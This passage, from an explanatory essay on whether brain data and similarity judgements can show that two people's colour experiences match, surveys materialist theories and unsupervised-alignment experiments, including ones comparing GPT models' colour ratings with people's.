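Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi then concluded in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objected that they define intelligence as performing functions of any kind. On that definition, any capacity that cognitive science can measure counts as intelligence, so no experiment on such capacities could provide evidence of consciousness. Fleming thinks it is an empirical question whether functions such as global availability depend on biological detail, and he finds it arbitrary to suspect that only consciousness does. The answer also matters for comparing living people such as Ann and Ben. If the details of metabolism affect how an experience feels, a researcher who compares only firing rates may be comparing the wrong thing.

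### Similarity

Suppose that Ann's colour experience depends on how fast two groups of neurons fire, in spikes per second, and consider the three states (10, 20), (11, 20) and (40, 5). If we plot the rates as points on a graph, the distance between (10, 20) and (40, 5) is √(30² + 15²), or about 33.5. Now suppose that Ann experiences red in the first state, green in the second and orange in the third. The table compares the distances between the states with the ratings Ann gave in the earlier example.

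| Pair of experiences | Distance between firing rates | Ann's rating of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 1.0 | 7 |
| Green and orange | 32.6 | 6 |
| Red and orange | 33.5 | 2 |

The smaller the distance between the firing rates, the larger the difference Ann reports. A researcher who relied on the firing rates would conclude that red and green look almost the same to Ann. Yet this rule is still consistent with supervenience, because each pair of rates corresponds to one experience, so Ann's experience cannot change unless a rate does.

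The researcher needs what philosophers call similarity-based supervenience, which means that things that differ little physically never differ much in experience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, ordinary supervenience does not imply this, because a small physical difference could come with a large mental one. Similarity-based supervenience does not imply ordinary supervenience either, because large differences in experience might always require large physical differences while small ones require none. The encyclopedia leaves open whether similarity-based supervenience has any interesting philosophical use, but comparing experiences through the brain seems to be one.

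There is some reason to think real brains do not follow a rule this jumpy. Firing rates fluctuate from moment to moment, often by more than one spike per second. If such a change could turn red into green, the tomato would seem to flicker as Ann looked at it. Since it doesn't, small differences in whatever brain property determines colour experience probably do not produce large differences in the colour experienced. But this argument covers only differences about as small as the brain's noise, and the differences between two people's brains are much larger.

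A second rule has the opposite problem. Suppose that (10, 20) and (40, 5) both go with the same red, and (11, 20) goes with a very slightly more orange red. Nearby states now go with similar experiences, but two distant states go with the same one. This is multiple realisation, in which physically different states produce the same kind of experience. The scanner would show a large difference between two moments when Ann sees exactly the same colour.

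To draw conclusions both from similar brain states and from different ones, a researcher needs a limit on each side. If F is the rule that assigns an experience to each brain state, then for all brain states p and q,

k × d_brain(p, q) ≤ d_exp(F(p), F(q)) ≤ K × d_brain(p, q),

where d_brain and d_exp are the distances between brain states and between experiences, and k and K are positive numbers. The right-hand limit prevents similar brain states from having very different experiences. The left-hand limit prevents very different brain states from having the same experience, and multiple realisation breaks it. The two numbers also have to be fairly close together. Under the first rule, K would have to be at least 7 and k no more than about 0.06, so a given distance between firing rates would reveal almost nothing about how different the experiences were.

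### Structure-preserving mappings

Many researchers rely on the less exact requirement that relations among brain states match relations among experiences. Fink and colleagues compare this to a weather map, where the spacing of the lines corresponds to differences in air pressure, although the map itself has no such differences. Similarly, Ann's neural activity when she sees red only has to stand in the right relations to her neural activity when she sees other colours, and the neurons themselves do not have to be red.

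A mapping h from brain states to experiences preserves a relation R if, whenever R holds between brain states a and b, a corresponding relation S holds between h(a) and h(b). Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism. Fink and colleagues expect h to be many-to-one, so that every experience in the domain has at least one brain state and some have several. They expect this because brains change. After some of Ann's neurons die, others may take over their work, and she may go on seeing colours as before. Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate also allows one experience to have several brain states.

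A many-to-one mapping can preserve some relations but not others. The second rule above preserves the relation "is a neighbour of", because neighbouring firing rates go with neighbouring colours, but it does not preserve "is nearer to this than to that". The state (10, 20) is nearer to (11, 20) than to (40, 5), yet it goes with the same experience as (40, 5). If distant brain states can produce the same experience, researchers cannot expect distances in the brain to match all the distances between experiences.

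Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that a structure-preserving mapping exists. If the assumption were true, researchers could look for the neural correlate of colour experience by searching the brain for something with the structure of colour, perhaps without establishing on each trial whether the person was conscious of the stimulus. Any theory whose mapping does not preserve structure would also be false, including integrated information theory in its current mathematical form.

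One of Kleiner's objections is that the assumption is empty unless researchers know both structures in advance, as the first rule for firing rates illustrates. A researcher could define the "distance" between two of Ann's brain states as the difference she reports between the experiences. Red and green would then be 7 apart in the brain, and the match would be perfect but uninformative.

Kleiner also objects that a structure-preserving mapping does not explain why experience has its structure. An explanation should show how the structure would have been different if the brain had been different, whereas the mapping only pairs the points of two structures that are already given. He compares the brain to the code of a computer game, which generates a visual scene without sharing the scene's structure. This is a strong objection to treating the mapping as a theory of consciousness. The objection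 matters less if a researcher treats the mapping as a hypothesis about Ann, chooses a measure of distance in the brain beforehand, and then checks whether it predicts her judgements.

A researcher who chooses a measure beforehand needs a reason to prefer it. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, suggest looking at how the rest of the brain uses the activity. They borrow Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The resemblance has no effect on anything, and a pattern of neural activity could resemble the structure of colour in the same accidental way. They therefore require that later processing use the relations among the activity patterns and carry them through to behaviour. They argue that patterns of activation can meet this requirement but that anatomical and causal structures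 in the brain do not.

If later stages of Ann's visual system respond very differently to (10, 20) and (11, 20), then on this approach the two states are not close. The measure of distance is then based on how her brain works rather than on what the researcher prefers. But Paßler and Doerig accept that experiments of this kind measure a mapping from brain to behaviour, so they too need a bridging principle that Ann's similarity ratings reflect her experience under normal conditions.

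### Uniformity

Suppose Ann's firing rates predict which colours she will find alike. To use the same rule on Ben, the researcher must also assume uniformity, meaning that the rule holds for both of them.

It may look as if supervenience already guarantees this, since it connects the same physical states with the same experiences in everyone. But that holds only for complete physical states, and the researcher records only a part. Write n for the recorded activity and b for everything else that might matter, such as the wiring of the brain. Supervenience allows us to write

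experience = F(n, b),

with a single F for everyone. In Ann, b stays roughly constant, so experiments on her reveal F(n, b_Ann). Experiments on Ben would concern F(n, b_Ben), which may be a different function of n. If the two groups of neurons have swapped places in Ben's brain, for instance, his (20, 10) may do what (10, 20) does in Ann's. If n included everything that matters, b would drop out and the rule would be the same for both. Nobody knows that any existing recording is as complete as that.

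Structuralists such as Fink and colleagues can compare Ann's and Ben's experiences without assuming uniformity, by comparing the place each experience occupies in that person's structure. Intrinsicalists must assume uniformity in its full strength.

### Type identity and multiple realisation

Materialist theories differ in which of these assumptions they supply. According to the type identity theory, each kind of experience is identical to one kind of physical state. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, uses the example of an experience that is identical to a certain rhythm of activity between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. On this theory, Ann and Ben would have the same experience by both being in that kind of brain state.

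The identity theory implies supervenience, because nothing can differ from itself. If the physical kind it identifies with an experience is a kind of brain state, the theory also implies location, as well as uniformity for exact matches, since anyone in that brain state has that experience. Materialists still have to assume relevance, because the theory doesn't specify which physical kind is the right one. They also have to assume similarity. If red and orange experiences are brain states, their likeness must be a likeness between brain states, but they might be alike in a respect that the scanner doesn't measure.

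Block defends identities of this kind by pointing to what they explain. Ice floats because H₂O molecules form an open lattice when they freeze, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. If water were merely correlated with H₂O, the same chemistry would explain only why something correlated with ice floats on something correlated with water. *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) makes a similar case for identifying experiences with functions, arguing that the identity would explain why the structure of experience matches the organisation of the brain. This argument assumes that the two do match.

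In 1967, Putnam raised the standard objection to identifying pain with a kind of brain state. He argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs may all feel pain, but that the same kind of physical and chemical state is unlikely to occur in all of them whenever they feel it. An octopus's nervous system is very different from ours. If an octopus can feel pain, pain cannot be identical to a kind of state that only human brains have.

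William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different species, partly by what those areas do. They argued that the objection is appealing because philosophers describe the mental state loosely, as "pain" or "hunger", but the brain state in minute detail. For example, the firing rates (10, 20) and (40, 5) look like two different realisations of red, but both pairs multiply to 200. If the rest of Ann's brain responds only to the product of the two rates, she has been in the same state both times.

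Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued in their 2016 book on multiple realisation that genuine cases are rarer than philosophers have supposed. They count a case as genuine only if two things do the same job in relevantly different ways. Two corkscrews that pull the cork by different mechanisms may qualify, but two that differ only in colour do not.

Putnam's objection also has a weakness when applied to felt experience. To know that the octopus is a case of multiple realisation, we would have to know that its pain feels like ours, which is what researchers want the brain data to settle. Block distinguishes the role of pain from the experience of it. Several physical states can play the role without the experience having several physical bases, because some of those states might involve no pain at all. The octopus's behaviour is evidence that it has a state playing this role, which leaves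 open whether that state feels like our pain.

Jaegwon Kim proposed another way to protect identity theories. If thought has different physical bases in humans and Martians, he argued, then human thought and Martian thought belong to two different sciences, and the shared word "thought" does not refer to a real kind. Block can accept this for thought but not for experience. If a human pain and a Martian pain really feel alike, that likeness is a fact, and a scientist should want to know its basis. A theory that splits pain into a human kind and an octopus kind provides no physical basis for comparing them.

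### Functionalism

For a functionalist, Ann and Ben have the same experience if they are in states that play the same role, whichever neurons are involved and even if none are. Functionalism implies supervenience as long as only physical things play the roles. Whether it also implies location depends on what the role includes. If the role of seeing red includes ripe tomatoes as well as signals from the eye, part of the basis lies outside Ann's head.

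The functionalist still has to say how finely to describe the role. Block distinguishes roles that can be specified with common sense from those that require a developed psychology. For example, everybody knows that pain makes people moan, but few people know that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus grows with the strength of the stimulus. If the description is too coarse, Ann and Ben will see the same red by definition, but if it includes every association Ben has with tomatoes, no two people will have the same experience.

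Functionalism implies that two people whose brain states play the same role have the same experience. It removes the reason to expect this of people with the same firing rates, because (10, 20) might do in Ann's brain what (40, 5) does in Ben's. A researcher would have to find out what each state does in each brain before comparing them, and would also need a way to measure how similar two roles are, which functionalism alone does not provide.

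Critics doubt that having the same functional role is enough for having the same experience. Pautz and Stoljar, in their *Introduction* to Block's philosophy, describe his case of a billion people who communicate by radio and together control an artificial body. For an hour or so, the system might be functionally equivalent to one person. Block thought there was at least an initial reason to doubt that it would feel anything. A functionalist can accept that it would feel something, or can define the roles finely enough to exclude the system.

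### Externalist representationalism

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye held that how an experience feels depends on what it represents. On their view, Ann and Ben have the same experience of the tomato if their brains represent it, in the right way, as having the same properties. Dretske thought that a sensory state represents whatever evolution gave it the function of detecting. His theory is therefore externalist, meaning that two people with identical brains but different histories could have different experiences.

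Under this theory, supervenience holds for whole worlds, but the location assumption is false. The relevant property is the one that a brain state has the function of detecting, though researchers would still have to work out what that is. Uniformity holds wherever two subjects detect the same property, even if their neurons have nothing else in common, which would make it easier to compare species.

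The theory has more difficulty with similarity. If red and orange experiences are alike because the colours they represent are alike, we should find the likeness in the colours themselves. But as Paßler and Doerig point out, wavelengths form a line while hues form a circle, so the violet and red ends of the spectrum look alike although their wavelengths are the furthest apart. An externalist has to find a more complicated property of surfaces and lights whose arrangement matches that of the hues, or let the brain contribute to the similarities. The theory also has to explain the light that looks pure green to Ann and bluish to Ben. Either one of them is misrepresenting it, though both have normal colour vision, or their experiences represent different properties. Researchers can test in particular cases whether brain activity or the stimulus better predicts how similar two experiences seem.

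### Illusionism

Illusionists, such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, think that experiences only seem to have qualia. On their view, when Ann looks inward, her brain represents its own state as having a special felt redness, but nothing has that quality. If they are right, the question of whether her redness feels like Ben's wrongly assumes that there is a felt quality to compare. Ann and Ben can have "the same experience" only in the sense that the states producing the illusion are similar, as are the reactions and judgements that follow.

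Illusionists need little argument for supervenience, because they hold that there are no qualia to vary independently of the physical. For them, relevance, similarity and uniformity are assumptions about the mechanism by which people represent their own states. Researchers could test all three by ordinary methods, because a complete account of Ann's and Ben's judgements and their causes would leave nothing else to compare.

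The main objection is that the view denies something obvious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a closely related view, that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, highly counterintuitive and questions the reason for holding it. Some philosophers define qualia as intrinsic qualities that don't depend on function, and then conclude that qualia don't exist. One can instead reject the definition and hold that the experiences exist and are functional.

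### What Mary could compare

The best-known objection to all these forms of materialism is Frank Jackson's knowledge argument of 1982. Jackson imagines Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical and functional fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

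Materialists have given several replies:

- Mary gains an ability to imagine, recognise and remember red, and an ability is not knowledge of a fact (Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis).
- She gains a new concept of a fact she already knew (Brian Loar and Block).
- Someone who really knew every physical fact would already know what red looks like (Dennett).

Block illustrates the second reply with a cramp in his leg. He can think of it as a muscle contraction, or attend to the feeling and think of it as "this thing in my leg", so he has two concepts of one event. Similarly, Mary knew about the experience of red as a pattern of brain activity, and having the experience gives her a second way to think of it. This kind of new knowledge requires a new concept but no non-physical fact. Block admits that this does not explain how a concept from neuroscience and a concept from experience could refer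 to the same thing.

Comparing experiences does not depend on which reply is right. If similarity and uniformity hold, and Mary knows which brain property matters, she can work out in her room that the tomato looks much the same to Ann as to Ben, without knowing how it looks to either of them. Kleiner suggests that, if structuralists are right and Mary knew the place of red in the structure of experience, she might also be able to reconstruct the experience of red from her own experiences.

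### Block's harder problem

T. H. Huxley compared the way nervous tissue produces consciousness to the appearance of a genie when Aladdin rubs his lamp. The hard problem is to explain why a particular brain state goes with a particular experience, or with any experience at all. Block's harder problem concerns other minds and bears directly on uniformity.

His example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Suppose that Data's inner states are related to each other and to his behaviour in all the ways that common sense recognises in people. Suppose also that the states doing this work have nothing in common with our brains that our brains do not also share with toasters. The argument then runs:

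1. We have no reason to believe that such a being is impossible.
2. The match between Data's organisation and ours is a reason to think him conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it.
3. The difference in what he is made of does not justify the belief that he is not conscious.
4. We have no idea what kind of evidence would justify a belief either way.

One might object that like effects have like causes, so since our experiences help to cause our behaviour, Data's behaviour should have experiences among its causes too. Block replies by comparing two computers that perform the same calculations, one with electric currents and one with moving fluid. Fluid causes the second machine's output, but nobody should infer from the matching output that the first contains fluid.

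Block argues that two common materialist commitments conflict. Many materialists assume by default that all and only conscious beings share some deep physical property. On that assumption, Data is not conscious. But Block and many other materialists also hold that experience is real and cannot be defined by its function, which leaves open whether Data is conscious. A materialist could reply that experience has an "either–or" basis, in our kind of tissue or in Data's circuits. Block thinks we could never have good reason to believe this, even if it were true. Functionalists who define experience by its role avoid the conflict, because for them Data's organisation determines whether Data is conscious.

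The problem hardly affects comparisons between Ann and Ben, whose brains are made of the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement, but it does affect comparisons with the octopus, which, as Block notes, differs from us both physically and functionally. Any science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with nervous systems like ours. A researcher extending a human mapping to the octopus would want to check it against cases in which the octopus's experience is known, but there are none.

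### Emergence, and whether a dualist could do the same

Some people say that experience emerges from the brain, which can mean two different things. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and the laws that govern them, even if nobody would have guessed it. Ice's ability to float is weakly emergent, since a chemist can derive it from the way water molecules bond. If experience is weakly emergent, materialism is true.

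Strong emergence requires further basic laws. The philosopher C. D. Broad illustrated the idea in 1925 with the smell of ammonia. He thought a perfect mathematician who knew everything about atoms could predict the structure of the ammonia molecule, and perhaps its effects on the nose and brain, but not how it smells. Predicting the smell would require a law connecting it with the physical state, and no one could discover that law unless someone had smelled ammonia. In 2006, Chalmers considered consciousness the only clear case of strong emergence.

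Someone who believes in laws of this kind is not a materialist as this discussion uses the word, but could still compare experiences through the brain. For example, a dualist might think that basic laws connect brain states with experiences, that the laws are the same for everyone, and that similar brain states produce similar experiences. This dualist could use scans to estimate how alike Ann's and Ben's experiences are. A materialist could not do this if they thought that small changes in the brain can cause large jumps in experience, as in the first firing-rate rule, and that the places where these jumps occur vary with each person's wiring. The comparison therefore depends mostly on similarity and uniformity, and materialism does not guarantee either of them.

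A dualist can reasonably expect psychophysical laws, like the laws of physics, not to mention particular people. A materialist might object that the dualist has no right to assume uniform laws, because if experience is something extra, perhaps each person has a different set of laws, or God decides each case separately. Dualists who believed this could not compare Ann with Ben. But materialism itself guarantees the same experience only for complete physical duplicates, which Ann and Ben are not.

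An identity theorist has the better reply that if experiences are brain states, the relations among them should correspond to relations in the brain, whereas a dualist has to treat the correspondence as a further fact about the laws. This gives the materialist some reason to expect similarity to hold for the right physical property. It does not show which property that is, and once the dualist has accepted the laws, both make the same predictions about Ann's ratings and her brain. Kleiner likewise argues that researchers can use structural methods whether they are physicalists, dualists or idealists, who think that reality is fundamentally mental. A close match between brain activity and judged similarity would therefore not be evidence against a dualism with uniform laws.

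## Experiments that compare people's similarity judgements

Similarity ratings can show whether Ann's colours and Ben's have the same arrangement, but not whether structuralists or intrinsicalists are right. Psychologists have compared such arrangements since the 1960s, and a newer method lets them do it without assuming that a red patch looks the same to everyone.

### From ratings to a map

The researcher starts with a table of similarity ratings, one for each pair of colours. Multidimensional scaling turns the table into a map by giving each colour a point and moving the points until the distances between them fit the ratings as well as possible. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard published an influential version that uses only the order of the ratings, so the pair that people find least alike should end up furthest apart, and so on. He applied it to ratings Gösta Ekman had collected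 for 14 colours, and the points fell roughly on a circle. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* describes the fuller map that vision scientists use, in which hue runs round the circle, brightness runs upwards and the most vivid colours lie furthest from the central axis.

In the earlier example, Ann rated red and orange 2 apart, orange and green 6, and red and green 7. On her map, red and green are at the two ends of a line 7 units long. Orange is 1.2 units along the line from red and 1.6 units to one side, since only that point and its mirror image are 2 units from red and 6 from green. If Ann had rated the three pairs 2, 3 and 7, no map could have fitted exactly, because colours that are 2 and 3 units from orange can be at most 5 units from each other. Distance is also the same in both directions, but similarity ratings may not be. Amos Tversky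 found in 1977 that people thought North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. For colours, the map usually fits well enough to be useful, but it loses some of the information in the ratings.

### Matching two maps without labels

To compare Ann's table with Ben's, researchers have mostly used representational similarity analysis (RSA). They list the distances in each table in the same order and calculate the correlation between the two lists. As *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) points out, this assumes a fixed mapping between the items. RSA therefore assumes what is in doubt, that Ann's experience of the red patch corresponds to Ben's.

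Suppose that Ben's experiences are one step further round the colour circle than Ann's, so that a red patch looks to him the way an orange patch looks to her. If human colours are unevenly spaced, his similarity ratings will differ from hers for the same pairs of patches. RSA would give a lower correlation but wouldn't show why. A method that could pair his red patch with her orange one would find a close match and reveal the shift.

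Unsupervised alignment has this freedom. The usual form is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the matching that minimises

cost(Γ) = Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The symbols mean the following:

- D_ij is the distance between Ann's colours i and j.
- D′_kl is the distance between Ben's colours k and l.
- Γ_ik is the share of Ann's colour i that the matching assigns to Ben's colour k. With n colours, the shares belonging to each colour, Ann's or Ben's, add up to 1/n.

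If a matching pairs i with k and j with l, the distance from i to j should equal the distance from k to l, and every mismatch adds to the penalty. The formula doesn't use any distances between Ann's colours and Ben's, which nobody could measure.

An example with three colours shows how it works. Suppose Ann's distances are 1 for red and orange, 2 for orange and green, and 2.5 for red and green. Ben's three colours have their names removed and are labelled X, Y and Z. His distances are 1 for X and Y, 2 for Y and Z, and 2.5 for X and Z. Ann's colours can be paired one to one with Ben's in six ways. The last column gives the costs when both people's distances are 1, 2.25 and 2.25 instead.

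| Red, orange, green paired with | Cost with 1, 2, 2.5 | Cost with 1, 2.25, 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 0 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.11 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| X, Z, Y | 1.00 | 0.69 |

In the second row, orange and green are 2 apart, but their partners X and Z are 2.5 apart. Red and green are 2.5 apart, but their partners Y and Z are 2 apart. Each mismatch adds 0.5² = 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The formula counts every pair in both orders and weights each combination by 1/9, so the cost is 2 × 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 0.11.

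If the distances between the three colours are 1, 2 and 2.5, only one matching fits exactly, so the distances alone identify all three colours. If they are 1, 2.25 and 2.25, two matchings fit equally well. Green must go with Z, but red could go with X or Y, and more careful measurement would not settle which.

### The 93-colour experiment

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied the method to 93 colours. Participants, recruited online, used their own computers. On each trial, two coloured discs appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second, and the participant then rated on an eight-step scale how different they looked. Everyone rated their set of pairs twice. The researchers excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5 or who failed too many attention checks.

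That left 426 of 488 people with typical colour vision. A second sample of 548 people said they were colour-blind, and the researchers gave them an online version of the Ishihara test, in which numbers are hidden among coloured dots. The test included some plates that colour-blind people can read, to catch anyone who was pretending. After all the checks, 257 people remained, most of whom probably had some degree of red–green colour blindness.

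Including each colour paired with itself, 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people, which comes to about two ratings per pair, and fitted a map to each pool. They chose the positions x_i that minimise

Σ (‖x_i − x_j‖ − S_ij)² + λ Σ ‖x_i‖₁.

S_ij is a rating and ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between two colours on the map. The second term penalises large coordinates to keep the map, which could use up to 20 dimensions, from fitting noise in the ratings. The researchers set the penalty's strength, λ, by checking how well the map predicted ratings they had held back.

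There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match 93 colours, too many to try, so the researchers ran the search 200 times from random starting points and kept the matching that fit best. They looked at the labels only afterwards, to see how often the method had paired a colour with itself. They repeated the procedure with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison.

| Groups compared | Correlation in one example pair | Correct match ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
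|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

A first-place rate of 51% is better than it may sound, because many of the 93 colours look similar. The top-five rate of 94% suggests that most errors were small.

The method did little better than chance at matching colours between the two kinds of colour vision, although the tables in the example pair correlated at 0.66. Kawakita and colleagues attributed the failure to local differences. Greenish and reddish colours lie close together on the colour-blind group's map, while they are far apart on the other map. A correlation gives every pair of colours the same weight. If 15 of the colours were reds and 15 were greens, only about 5% of the pairs would contain a red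 and a green, and the rest could agree well enough to keep the correlation high. In the researchers' simulations, the matching rate ranged from almost perfect down to chance, even though all the tables correlated at about 0.7.

Local differences do not fully explain why colour-blind people's blues failed to match typical people's blues. Moving red and green together may flatten the colour-blind map, so that it fits the typical map almost as well back to front as the right way round. The method could then mismatch nearly every colour even though most of the distances agreed. The matching rate is therefore a poor measure of how different two people's colours are. The result supports the claim that colour-blind people's colours have a different structure, but not the stronger structuralist claim that every one of their colours looks different. The two samples did slightly different versions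 of the task, with the discs in different places and the eight steps numbered differently. This is unlikely to have moved red towards green, but keeping the task the same would have made the comparison cleaner.

### What a successful match leaves open

Kawakita and colleagues also treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Even a unique match can hide a swap. For example, suppose Ann sees three patches at 0, 10 and 50 degrees on a perfectly even colour circle, so the distances between them are 10, 40 and 50. Ben's experiences are all turned by 180 degrees, so he sees the same patches at 180, 190 and 230 degrees, with the same distances between them. The only matching with zero cost pairs each patch with itself, even though every patch looks different to Ben than it does to Ann. The match is unique because the researcher happened to choose unevenly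 spaced patches, and their spacing doesn't show whether the circle itself is even. A successful match with 93 colours therefore does not rule out a swap that leaves every similarity unchanged.

The other limit is that the experiment compared groups. Two large random samples from one population will have similar averages however much the people in them differ. If a tenth of the population had rearranged colours, each group would contain about a tenth of such people, and the groups would still match. Oizumi, one of the study's lead researchers, acknowledged in a University of Tokyo press release that the team could not say anything about individual differences. The team estimated that reliably comparing two individuals would need more than 4,000 judgements from each, nearly as many as there are pairs of colours.

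They also suggest asking people to compare colours with sounds and other sensations. They reason that an experience with more relations is easier to tell apart from the rest. Lyre relied on relations between the senses when he argued against swapped colours, and these experiments would provide some data to support the idea.

### Choosing colours that can be told apart

The spacing of the colours matters even when nobody's experiences are swapped. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, examined a published set of nine equally vivid hues, evenly spaced round a standard colour wheel. If experience followed that wheel exactly, nine rotations and nine reflections would fit equally well, just as sixteen relabellings did for the circle of eight hues. When they simulated such a ring, giving the search 64 times as many starting points only reduced the average error from 0.638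 to 0.623 on their scale. Adding more hues to the ring does not help either, because the larger ring has the same kind of symmetry.

The colours were easier to match correctly from real observers' judgements than from the idealised wheel. Rotating the nine hues produced a relative mismatch of 0.26 in the observers' judgements, compared with at most 0.003 on the wheel, and with enough starting points the method recovered the right matching every time. So the nine hues do not look evenly spaced to people. This fits what Hardin and others said about the asymmetries of colour, but it could also mean only that equal steps on the wheel are not equal steps in experience.

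Xu and Kanan then tested whether a better choice of colours improves alignment. They took 93 sets of internal activity from 12 artificial vision models and split each set in half, so that they knew the correct matching in advance. The recovered matching was badly wrong in 75% of cases with the nine equally vivid hues, but in 2% with nine colours that were chosen to avoid symmetry and also varied in vividness and lightness. Experimenters can choose such colours before they collect any data.

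### Differences between individuals

Researchers can compare individuals without having each person judge every pair of colours if they use fewer colours or a more efficient task. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, had people compare 58 colours three at a time and built a separate three-dimensional map for each person. Each map predicted that person's remaining judgements better than other people's maps or a standard colour space did. The maps fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and the other with smoother transitions between colours.

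The differences are reliable, but they could come from how people make the judgements rather than from how colours look to them. Someone who silently names each colour before answering would probably rate two reds as more similar, and a red and an orange as less similar, than someone who just looks. The two people could then be placed in different clusters even if their experiences were the same.

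Oizumi, Tsuchiya and other colleagues compared individuals in a 2026 preprint, *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures*, aiming to classify people's colour experiences by their structure. In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) predict which differences such work should find. They argue that features that vary continuously, such as hue or position, should have the same overall shape in everyone whose senses handle changes in them the same way, but that relations among things people learn to recognise, such as cats and dogs, may vary with each person's history. They propose testing the first claim before measuring how far people agree on the second. The first test is weak because an uneven colour circle has the same overall shape as an even one, so Ann and Ben could pass it and still disagree about many distances.

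### Children

If people judged the similarity of colours by what they know about colour words, young children should judge it differently from adults. Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues tested this in *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025), using a four-point scale and an interface simple enough for three-year-olds. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), they tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults on nine colours. The children's similarity structures were nearly the same as the adults', and the small differences for some pairs of colours faded with age. Moriguchi said the consistency surprised the team because children's understanding and use of colour names change so much over those years.

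Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, doubt that even the small differences are real. They simulated children by adding noise to the ratings of randomly chosen adults. They replaced 20% of the ratings with random ones for a simulated three-year-old and 5% for a simulated twelve-year-old, and added further variation that shrank with age. The simulated children showed the same age differences as the real ones.

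Errors at the end of a rating scale can only move the average towards the middle. Suppose that all adults give a pair of colours a 1, the lowest rating. A random answer on a four-point scale averages 2.5, so if a fifth of the three-year-olds' answers are random, their average for that pair is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. The twelve-year-olds, who answer more carefully, average about 1.08. Only the children's care in answering has changed, but the averages make it look as if children's experience of colour gradually approaches that of adults.

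The simulation shows that noise is enough to explain the age differences, but not that noise did cause them. If children's ratings are adult ratings plus noise, the underlying structure is the same from the age of three, and the main finding is stronger than Moriguchi and colleagues claimed.

### Judging colours without seeing them

A person can also know that orange is closer to red than to blue without having seen any of them. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people who had been blind from birth to compare colour names, and their answers formed a rough colour circle. In 2018 Armin Saysani and colleagues also found that blind people's judgements resembled those of sighted people. Blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, and evidently learn enough from it to judge which colours are similar. They presumably have no colour experiences, so similarity ratings can have the right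 structure without measuring experience.

People who are blind from birth are a better test of the method than machines are. A structuralist can exclude machines by assuming that both parties in a comparison are conscious, but that assumption doesn't exclude blind people, who are certainly conscious. The structuralist has to say instead that blind people's colour judgements are about words, and that only judgements of colours a person is actually seeing count as evidence of how colours look.

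Language models are a more extreme case of learning from talk. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's earlier language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of every pair of the same 93 colours. The models received each colour as a short code like those web designers use. For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces: RGB, which records how much red, green and blue light a screen emits, and LAB, which aims to approximate perceived differences.

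| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

By this measure GPT-4 was far closer to people with typical colour vision than colour-blind people were. Its 91.4% does not show that it was closer to them than they are to one another, because this analysis averaged the ratings of all 426 people, which left less noise than in the comparisons between groups of 128. The poor results for RGB and LAB suggest that GPT-4 did not just apply one of these standard formulas to the codes. It had probably learned the structure from what sighted people write. A version that received images of the colours matched slightly less well.

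More recent models do well on a clinical test too. In the Farnsworth D-15 test, a person puts 15 coloured caps in order of hue, and the mistakes reveal the type of colour blindness. In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), every leading vision-language model ordered the caps as a typical viewer would. When told to answer as a colour-blind person, the models reproduced only part of the pattern that textbooks describe. Nobody thinks a simple sorting rule sees anything, yet one produced the right pattern in all 60 trials by ordering the caps along the only colour direction such a person can still see.

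### Whether ratings measure experience or knowledge

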